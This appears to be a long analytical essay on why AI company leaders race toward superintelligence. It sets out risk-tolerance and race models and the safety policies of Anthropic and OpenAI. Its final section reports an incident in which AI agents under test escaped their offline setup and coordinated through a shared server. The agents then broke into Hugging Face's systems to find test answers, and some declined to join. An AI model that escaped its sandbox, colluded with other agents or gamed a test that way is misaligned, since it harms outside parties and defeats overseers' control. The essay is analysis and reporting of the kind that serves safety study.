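Unlimited wealth is worth a risk of only 7% in this model, partly because satisfaction has an upper limit. Jones assumes that an average American values a year of life at six times a year's consumption. With γ = 2, satisfaction then equals 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is a person's consumption as a multiple of today's American average. An average person scores 6, and no amount of money can raise anyone above 7. Going from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of 14%, but ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, so the justified risk falls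 to 7%.

Someone who already consumes a thousand times the average scores 6.999, so by the same formula he should accept a risk of only about 1 in 7,000 for unlimited wealth. Jones likewise concludes that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for higher living standards. In slides for a later talk, Jones (2025) wondered whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse", which would bring them closer to the top row of the table. But in the Dutch and Chinese experiments, people who ran businesses were no keener on lotteries than the managers or ordinary residents they were compared with.

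Longer life is a stronger reason to gamble than wealth, as the last column shows. A person gets little from a fourth television, but halving his yearly chance of dying would directly offset the chance that AI kills him. Growiec and Prettner (2025) found in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a related analysis of wealth, that a planner with realistic risk aversion might refuse to develop transformative AI if the risk of extinction couldn't be eliminated.

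Valuing one's life highly is also a reason to spend heavily on safety. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than America's yearly output per head. On that basis, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that spending 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade could be justified, even if people cared nothing for future generations. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, though in a third of them it was zero because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. A selfish leader who finds the gamble attractive should therefore still want someone to spend heavily on improving the odds.

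### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a risky operation for heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will kill him.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live about 1,400 more years, and the break-even formula puts the maximum risk at 97%. He doesn't recommend taking that risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive now. When a critic on the forum LessWrong complained that the paper got its result by "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems", Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a more complicated ethical question and didn't endorse the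 standpoint of people alive now as the whole answer.

It also considers when to launch, since a patient can wait for a better surgeon. Suppose the risk of a fatal launch falls at a continuous yearly rate *r* as safety research advances. People meanwhile die at a yearly rate *m*<sub>0</sub>, which a successful launch would cut to *m*<sub>1</sub>. They maximise their expected years by launching once the risk has fallen to

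(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

Until then, the safety gained by waiting outweighs the lives lost. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19%. The table shows how long to wait and comes from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that counts all years equally.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk today: 5% | Risk today: 20% | Risk today: 50% |
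|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if the research works very quickly. The middle entry, a wait of eight months, is sensitive to other assumptions. If people discount future years by 3% annually, the best wait rises to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch now. If Bostrom's usual allowance for the diminishing value of extra life is then added, the best choice is to wait 1.1 years.

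Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once developers can study the finished system. He therefore suggests moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

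### Now or a year from now?

Bostrom's model probably overstates the danger of waiting for a middle-aged leader. It assumes an average of 40 more years of life and a 2.5% risk of death every year, though the real risk starts lower and rises with age. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day worldwide works out to an average yearly risk of about 0.8%. For an American man in his early forties, like Altman or Amodei, the yearly risk is roughly 0.4%.

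Suppose a man with that risk could launch a superintelligence today with a 20% chance of killing everyone. His chance of surviving the launch is 80%. If he waits a year, he has a 99.6% chance of living to see the launch, and then faces a new risk *p*. Waiting improves his overall chance if

0.996 × (1 − *p*) > 0.80.

A year's delay is worth it if it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to below about 19.68%, a drop of about 0.32 percentage points. An 80-year-old man with a 6% chance of dying that year would need a drop of about 5 points.

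The younger man could have reason to wait much longer. Suppose his yearly risk of dying doubles every eight years, as adult mortality roughly does, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year. Waiting about nine years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model, then gives him the best chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, 87% instead of 80% with an immediate launch. This calculation covers only survival, so a man who was impatient for a better life would launch sooner.

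The mortality argument can therefore support building superintelligence without supporting haste. Bostrom thinks the old, the sick, the poor and the unhappy have the most to gain from an early launch. AI leaders are mostly rich and middle-aged, so if they cared only about their own survival and comfort, they should be more patient than most people. A delay helps much less if rivals carry on, which is the situation in Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

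### Amodei's reasons for urgency

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives personal reasons for wanting AI's medical benefits soon. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that he feels "the urgency personally".

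This is a stated motive, and nobody can check how much it influences his decisions, but it is easy to understand. A delay of a few years looks small in a model, but a cure that came one day too late would have been as useless to his father as one that came ten years too late. Many people who are ill now would die during such a delay.

Yet the essay argues for slowing down. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes that even an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk" if companies used it to advance alignment. For a man with a 0.4% yearly chance of dying and a 20% launch risk, a two-year wait would be worthwhile if it cut the launch risk by about 0.65 percentage points. If Amodei is right about what the extra time could achieve, his own survival is a reason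 to wait.

### Does expecting extinction make people impatient?

Fear of extinction could also make a person care less about the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows how with a simple model. If a person's yearly chance of dying from causes other than human extinction is *m*, and humanity's yearly chance of extinction is *M*, a selfish person gives next year's happiness a weight of (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) compared with this year's. Both dangers make him impatient, because he may not be there to enjoy what he saves.

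People who care about their descendants can value benefits that arrive after their own deaths, since their children will still enjoy them. Extinction would leave no descendants to benefit, so the risk of it lowers the value of future benefits. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction and no other reason to discount, a benefit 20 years away keeps 82% of its value. With a 5% risk, it keeps only 36%. A greater danger can therefore weaken the incentive to invest in preventing it.

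Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure will work, because that belief lowers the risk they expect and makes the future worth more to them. This matters for AI leaders, who often say that their safety work reduces the danger. The paradox fits better with someone who expects rivals to cause a disaster whatever he does, and so chooses to enjoy his salary in the meantime. The paradox is a mathematical result, though, and Growiec and Prettner didn't test whether people with a high p(doom) behave this way.

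Impatience also makes the gamble less attractive if the prize is a very long life. A person who heavily discounts the future places little value on an extra thousand years, and he risks losing the next few decades, which he values most. In Bostrom's model, discounting always favours a later launch when the only benefit is longer life, and it favours an earlier one only if life after the launch would also be much better.

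### The other patients

The surgery comparison leaves out that most of the patients haven't agreed to the operation. Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full Speed Ahead* that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether Häggström lives to 65. He finds acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Even if launching soon were the best choice for Amodei, that wouldn't give him the right to make it for Häggström.

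People's interests also differ too much for one level of risk to suit everybody. Suppose a successful AI left everyone with 80 years to live. By the break-even formula, an 80-year-old who would otherwise have 8 years left should accept a risk of up to 90%, but a child who would otherwise have 70 should accept no more than 12.5%. Many grandparents would presumably refuse a gamble that was good for them but bad for their grandchildren. Bostrom points out that younger people might accept more risk for their parents' sake.

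Humanity can wait longer than any person can, because it doesn't die of old age. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher one. A leader's fear of death could therefore make him more reckless with everyone's lives than he would be from ignoring harm to others alone.

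Caring about future people doesn't always lower the acceptable risk. Jones imagines a world in which the same number of people are born each year and AI would double everyone's lifespan. Someone who wants to maximise total happiness and gives future people full weight would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange. Jones notes that in his models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse and would set a lower limit.

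### Motives other than survival

Larry Page and Richard Sutton have each given reasons not to treat replacement by AI as a complete loss. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes an account in which Page told Musk that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources and the best would win. Sutton has said that humans succeeded earlier species, and that it is arrogant to think our form should last forever.

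Suppose someone with Page's or Sutton's views rates today's world at 40, a future with both humans and AI at 80, and one with only AI at 40. He has nothing to lose by going ahead, because the worst outcome is no worse than the present. But an AI that killed everyone might not create anything Page or Sutton would value. Their view is also a poor explanation of the leaders' conduct, because neither man runs a frontier AI company and Musk fell out with Page over it.

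Musk's wish to be "alive to see it happen" suggests that curiosity is one of his motives. He said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be. He could satisfy his curiosity even if the gamble failed, provided he had time to watch. If seeing superintelligence were worth five years of life to him, the limit in the example with 40 and 80 years would rise from 50% to about 56%. But the remark was casual, so it is weak evidence of his motives. Curiosity also gives him little reason to hurry, since a man in his fifties will probably still be alive in a few years.

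Money and status are better reasons to hurry than the hope of a longer life. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI researcher who earns a six- or seven-figure salary, gets respect from important people, and might join the "god-kings of Earth" if his company wins and humanity survives. A cure for ageing would help a leader just as much if a rival's AI discovered it, so wanting to live longer gives him no reason to finish first unless he thinks his own company is safer. The fame for building superintelligence, however, would go mainly to whoever did it first.

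## If rivals will build it anyway, does the shared danger still count?

A leader can fear that AI will kill him and still believe that staying out would change nothing. Musk gave roughly this reason in June 2025 for choosing to be a participant in AI rather than a spectator. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, he had held back because he didn't "want to make Terminator real", until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not".

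Musk's remark is a simple form of race logic. He predicts that others will build the technology anyway, and he would rather take part than stay out. If he is right, the danger will exist whatever he does. But one more competitor can make a race more dangerous for everybody, so his choice may still affect how large the danger is.

### What one more competitor does to a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*, where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI doesn't work properly, every team suffers the disaster.

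Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

If no team knows how capable it or its rivals are, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams, 75% for four and 80% for five. A fifth team that joined because the other four were racing anyway would be right that they were, but it would still raise the chance of disaster by five percentage points. These inputs are invented, and a newcomer that was much more careful than the others could reduce the danger instead.

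Friendlier teams take fewer risks. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five still run a 60% chance of disaster. When each of the two friendlier teams learns its own capability, the risk rises from zero to 56%, because a team that finds out it is weak takes fewer precautions to compensate. When both teams also know each other's capability, the risk is 42%, because the stronger team takes fewer precautions if the other is close behind.

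Fear of disaster restrains the teams in this model. Enmity, *e*, is how bad losing is compared with a disaster, so a worse disaster lowers *e* and makes the teams more careful.

### How the danger can cancel out

Tan reaches a starker conclusion with a different model, in which the players decide only whether to launch before a rival. Two players race to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI). The expected payoff to whoever launches first is

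(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the other player's is

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *V* is the value of a safe AGI.
- *S* is the share of that value that goes to the player who launches second.
- π (pi) is the probability that the AGI is safe.
- *D* is what a catastrophe would cost each player.
- *I* is the cost of launching.

A player wants to go first if the first payoff is larger than the second. Both contain the expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels out of the comparison. What remains is

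*V* > *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π].

If a rival will build the technology anyway, the size of the catastrophe no longer affects a player's decision. Waiting offers him no protection, because he would die in his rival's catastrophe just as surely as in his own.

Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and launching costs 1. Each player then wants to go first whenever the prize is worth more than 1.25, whether a catastrophe would cost him 100 or 1,000. But compared with a world in which nobody launches, launching is worthwhile only if

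*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π],

which comes to 26.25 if *D* is 100 and 251.25 if *D* is 1,000.

Between these two thresholds, the players race towards a result that neither wants. If the prize is worth 10 and *D* is 100, the first to launch expects to lose 13 and the other expects to lose 20. Both would prefer that nobody launched, because then neither would lose anything, but each would rather lose 13 than 20. Tan calls this range of prizes the "suicide region".

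The two formulas also show when such a region exists. As long as *S* is below one-half, racing starts at a lower prize than worthwhile launching does if

*D* > *SI*/[(1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)].

Any catastrophe at all is enough if the winner takes everything, and even if the second player would get a quarter of the prize, the damage has to be only 2.5 times the cost of launching. Tan's paper gives a different condition, which depends on *V* and doesn't follow from the two thresholds, but the error doesn't affect the main result. In the winner-takes-all example, the region grows by 0.25 for every extra unit of *D*, so a worse catastrophe makes the race less sensible but no less likely.

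Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike can expect peace to continue. That country is choosing between attacking and doing nothing, so the full destruction counts against attacking. He also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not by itself slow the race, even if it killed many people and convinced everyone that *D* was larger than they had thought.

The result also covers harm to other people. A player who cared about all eight billion people alive would have an enormous *D*, but it would still cancel. Most explanations explain why leaders accept the danger to themselves better than why they expose everyone else to it. If Tan's assumptions hold, race logic explains both without assuming that leaders are overconfident or selfish. The online race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han can't test his result because it made each player's risk private.

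### Why the most frightened leader may hurry most

The danger stops cancelling if a player thinks his own AGI would be safer than his rival's. Write π<sub>self</sub> for the probability that his would be safe and π<sub>rival</sub> for the probability that his rival's would be. In a winner-takes-all race, the advantage of going first is then

π<sub>self</sub>*V* − *I* + *D*(π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>).

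The last term, the saviour premium, brings the danger back into the decision as a reason to hurry. Suppose *D* is 100, launching costs 1, and a leader puts his own chance of safety at 80% and his rival's at 70%. The premium is then 10, so he should launch even if the product is worthless. He expects to lose 21 by launching and 30 by letting his rival go first.

A leader who fears a worse catastrophe needs a smaller safety advantage over his rivals to justify launching. If *D* is 1,000, he only has to believe that he is safer by a tenth of a percentage point. A leader can therefore have a high p(doom) and be eager to launch first.

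Tan finds this reasoning in the leaders' statements. He cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, Musk's description of xAI as a truth-seeking alternative to its competitors, and Altman's case for American-led AI as a hedge against authoritarian governments. Altman's case is about who would control a safe AI. That can also be a good reason to go first, but a larger catastrophe wouldn't make it stronger.

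The premium is a sound reason to race only if the leader's edge in safety is real. In that case, a leader who held back out of modesty would put people in more danger. The two founders described earlier each rated their own safety method 30 percentage points above the other's, although the methods were equally good. With *D* at 100, each founder sees a premium of 30 when the true figure is zero, so both race in the mistaken belief that the other's winning would be more dangerous.

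This is how overconfidence can matter even for a leader who openly expects disaster. He doesn't have to underestimate the danger from AI in general. He only has to overrate his own company compared with its rivals. (Tan connects the premium with the unilateralist's curse, though the curse needs nobody to feel superior.)

A real safety advantage can also disappear during the race. Suppose a careful company could make its AGI 80% safe if it took its time, but has to launch at 70% to beat a rival whose AGI would also be 70% safe. Its premium is then zero, because it would have been safer than its rival only if it hadn't raced.

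### What if the rival might hold back?

Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will launch if the player waits. His result depends heavily on this. Suppose instead that the rival would launch with probability *q*, and that otherwise nobody would. If the winner takes everything and both players are equally safe, going first is worthwhile only when

*V* > [*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*]/π.

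The table shows how large the prize must be before a player wants to go first, using the same 80% chance of safety and launch cost of 1.

| Chance that the rival launches if one waits | Prize needed if *D* = 100 | Prize needed if *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| 50% | 13.75 | 126.25 |
| 0% | 26.25 | 251.25 |

A one-in-ten chance that the rival holds back is enough to make the danger count again, because the player's own launch then raises the chance of a catastrophe from 18% to 20%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that increase means 160 million expected deaths. The prize needed to justify launching triples when *D* is 100 and is 21 times as large when *D* is 1,000.

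In 2015, Altman thought that almost certainly no one could stop AI, but with stakes this high, even a small chance of stopping it matters. If a rival were 99% likely to launch anyway, going first would still add 0.2 percentage points to the risk, or 16 million expected deaths.

The shared danger can stop being a reason to hold back if a leader believes his own AGI is even slightly safer than his rival's. Suppose the rival is 90% likely to launch. A leader who thinks his own AGI is 80% safe and his rival's about 78% safe will calculate that launching adds nothing to the danger. That two-point difference would be almost impossible to measure, and he could easily imagine it.

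Holding back can also help when the rival is certain to launch, if it gives the rival more time. Suppose that without a competitor close behind, the rival would launch later and have an 85% chance of safety instead of 80%. The prize needed to justify going first then rises from 1.25 to 7.5 if *D* is 100, and to 63.75 if *D* is 1,000. This could realistically happen, since Amodei himself says that being ahead speeds up the field. But the rival might instead use the extra time to catch up and be no more careful.

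The head of an AI company has more reason than most to think that somebody will launch. If he has four rivals and each independently has a 50% chance of holding back, the chance that at least one launches is 94%. Tan's model therefore fits his position better than that of a president facing a single foreign rival. But companies watch one another closely, so their decisions aren't independent. One company's restraint might make the others more willing to wait, or persuade them that they can now win.

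### When restraint can hold

Tan's players are already in a race. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask whether two countries could avoid starting one. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If only one accelerates, the other still builds AGI first with probability *x*, which is less than one-half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

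Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but the danger lowers its expected payoff by *c*. If *c* is larger than the gain, neither country benefits from accelerating while the other stays cautious. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, accelerating alone raises the expected prize by 16. The table shows what one country can expect.

| Who accelerates | Its payoff if *c* = 10 | Its payoff if *c* = 30 |
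|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 60 | 60 |
| This country alone | 66 | 46 |
| The rival alone | 34 | 14 |
| Both countries | 50 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but if both accelerate, each gets 50 instead of the 60 it would get if both were cautious. When *c* is 30, a country that accelerates while the other stays cautious gets 46 instead of 60, so an agreement could last because neither side would gain by cheating.

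Mutual racing remains stable too. If its rival accelerates, a country gains an extra 16 by joining in, however large *c* is, because it loses *c* either way. Tan found the same cancellation. A greater danger therefore doesn't stop a race that everyone expects, but it makes restraint possible for countries that can trust each other.

It also reduces how much trust they need. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if the probability that its rival will too is above 16/*c*. That threshold is 53% when *c* is 30 and 16% when *c* is 100. So two leaders who believe the stakes are enormous should be willing to hold back even if each seriously doubts that the other will.

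Restraint is harder when countries can profit from racing before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues also consider a game of many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries earn something in the meantime. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and accelerating alone earns one extra unit per round, *c* has to exceed 25 instead of 16 for two countries that never change course to both stay cautious. AI companies already earn a great deal from each new model, so this version may be more realistic. If countries can react to each other, the threat of future racing can discourage cheating, but the threat weakens as AGI gets close because there may be no later round in which to carry it out.

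The model assumes that both countries agree on how large *c* is. AI leaders don't agree, and one who thinks the danger is trivial will accelerate regardless of what the others believe. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a compatible result by adding risks that accumulate over time. These risks could create conditions for cooperation.

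*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a threshold for p(doom), the probability of doom, above which building is a losing bet if the other side has stopped. The threshold is *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the loss from doom, both compared with a world in which nobody builds. It is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't change the threshold, but it does make a player more afraid that the other side will cheat.

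The post points out that Amodei and Musk have both given estimates of at least 10%, so by their own numbers an agreement should be possible. Whether it is depends on how they value the two outcomes. Someone who cares only about their expected years of life, and thinks AI would double their remaining years, has a threshold of 50%, so at 10% they would rather build than see everyone stop. A commenter raised this point about life extension, and the post's author replied that it might well influence the heads of AI companies, if not governments.

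### The case against racing

Many supporters of racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is always the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from that view and change the payoffs step by step. At first, a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races.

They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because they think supporters of racing underrate the danger. Besides an AI escaping control, a race could end badly in ways that solving alignment wouldn't by itself prevent. Someone might misuse an obedient AI to seize power, a frightened rival might start a war to prevent defeat, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back.

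Racing also weakens the safety research that is supposed to make racing acceptable. Much of that research tests whether a model is dangerous, and a company gains little from a warning if competition keeps it from stopping. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them. This is a reasonable point about technical work, but laws and treaties take time however capable the models are.

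Next, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. A rival could steal the model, sabotage the project or catch up soon. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, since countries that cooperate can also share safety research and reduce the risk of war. With these changes, a country does better to hold back if its rival does.

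The numbers only rank the outcomes, and readers who reject the arguments can reject the changes. Even in the final version, a country whose rival is certain to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do in that case. They argue that the case is unrealistic, because no rival is bound to race whatever happens, and because racing can frighten a rival into racing too, so supporters of racing could create the threat they were responding to.

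Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar point in *The Manhattan Trap*. The usual case for an American race assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. But if both assumptions are true, a country that sees its rival about to win has a strong reason to go to war, and the greater the expected advantage, the stronger that reason becomes.

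### What about China?

Supporters of racing reply that an American company or government can slow down but can't make China do so, and that the world might then end up under an authoritarian government that nobody could ever remove. This worry is serious even if China is careful, because a perfectly safe Chinese superintelligence could still be terrible for people who lost their freedom to it.

Tan's model can include this reply. Suppose an American leader values winning at 10, a safe Chinese victory at −50 and a catastrophe at −100. With an 80% chance of safety, his expected value is −13 if he launches first and −60 if China does. He should hold back only if he thinks the chance that China will launch when he waits is below about 22%. If he values a catastrophe at −1,000 instead, the expected values fall to −193 and −240, and the threshold rises to about 80%. The China argument is therefore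 strong for someone who thinks extinction is only twice as bad as Chinese domination, but much weaker for someone who thinks it is 20 times as bad.

Some officials may be in the first group. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. People who think like this might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid coming second.

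How likely China is to race is disputed. Rendall and colleagues find no obvious sign in China's public statements or actions that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", including technology companies that benefit from it. This weakens the claim that China will certainly build superintelligence whatever America does, but it doesn't show that China would hold back. A government with a secret project would also avoid talking about it, and Chinese companies could race without a national plan.

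A more careful argument for racing is that a lead can provide time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the country give up part of it to work on alignment at the critical moment, and then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the lead became decisive, and that an American government might not choose to use its lead for safety. A lead of several months over China is also of little use to an American company that is only weeks ahead of another, unless all the American companies slow down together.

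The hardest objection to an agreement is that someone might cheat. Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can measure AI progress, and a country may refuse inspections that would reveal its secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that frontier development still needs very large computing centres, which are relatively easy to monitor. They admit that more efficient methods could change this, and that few concrete proposals exist for punishing a country that breaks the rules. But rivals have cooperated under worse conditions. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of a bomb.

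Even good monitoring could backfire late in a race. Tan expects it to calm both players while they are far from AGI, since each can see that it has time to be careful. But a player that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. Armstrong and colleagues found a related danger when teams know too much about one another. An agreement would therefore have to make coming second bearable as well as reveal who is ahead.

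Difficulties like these can justify doubts that an agreement would work, but they can't explain opposition to a workable one. *Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that anyone who thought both racing and losing to China would be horrible should at least raise the idea of a treaty. By September 2026, both Altman and Amodei had spoken in favour of slowing down, as one would expect from people who sincerely felt trapped in a race. In the original example, with *D* at 100, a leader who wanted to launch even though his rival had verifiably stopped would have to value the prize at more than 26.25. He would launch because he thought the gamble was worth it, and he would do the same if he had no rivals.

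## What did the leaders do when the warnings became concrete?

Leaders' actions show better than their words whether they feel trapped in a race or would build AI even without rivals, especially once a danger is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its AI agents had broken into another company's computers without being told to.

### What each explanation predicts

The main explanations imply different reactions to a clear warning.

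| Explanation | What a leader should do after the warning | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence or illusion of control | Change little, or trust his company's safeguards even more | He holds back his own models because he doubts his safeguards |
| Race logic | Call for everyone to slow down together, but do little alone | He slows down alone, or resists rules that would also bind his rivals |
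| A low estimate of the risk | Change course only if his estimate rises | He changes course while his estimate stays low |
| Insincerity | Say alarming things that cost him nothing | He gives up something valuable that he could have kept |

A leader who feels trapped in a race and one who only pretends to worry would both call for a joint slowdown and carry on in the meantime. We can learn more about leaders' motives from what they sacrifice, and from their attitude to rules that would bind everybody, than from such calls. A leader who shows restraint could still be gambling on a longer life, because a middle-aged gambler should welcome a delay that improves his odds.

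A break-in is also a much smaller event than extinction. It can show how leaders respond to evidence that they have lost control of a model, but not how they would behave if everyone's life were plainly at stake.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The moratorium letter that Musk signed, dated 22 March 2023, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Musk had registered xAI as a company in Nevada about two weeks earlier, and he announced it that July. Insincerity would explain this, since signing required no sacrifice and a pause would have given xAI time to catch up. Race logic would also explain it, because a person can want everyone to stop but be unwilling to stop alone.

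Anthropic made a more demanding promise that year, committing to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

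In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could take over the company's own AI research, in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
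- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a binding promise would matter most. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, is more direct. It says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, admit the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the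 framework.

So OpenAI can relax its safeguards if a rival does, and Anthropic has no firm duty to pause while a careless rival continues. Both positions follow from race logic, and the RAND model of two racing countries recommends much the same approach of holding back only when rivals do. But each company judges for itself whether its rivals are careless, which gives an insincere leader an easy excuse not to hold back. Anthropic gave up its old promise in anticipation of a situation it fears, in which careful developers pause and careless ones race on, though it acknowledges that this "has not yet arisen".

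On 4 June 2026, Anthropic asked AI developers to create a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause development. Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) reports that the company wanted this in case AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage the risks. Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own development if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to a passage quoted on Slashdot. It said that one company could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would mainly change which company led. *What's Happening Now*, which quotes that remark, adds that Hassabis had already said he was open to a pause if everyone joined it.

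Race logic predicts this kind of offer. But the offer required no action yet, because nobody had built a system for verifying a pause. Sceptics also noticed the timing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share sale only days before.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had left off the safeguards it uses in its public products to see the models' full abilities.

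According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to take the test separately and without internet access. They found a way online, left messages for one another on a shared server, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises the agents discussed. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, while others had doubts but continued.

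In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and the internet. When heavy agent activity crashed the server in early July, the people in charge of the response didn't understand the significance of those signs. They blocked a known weakness, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were online again, and three days later they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company was already monitoring many other training runs that summer, but not these tests.

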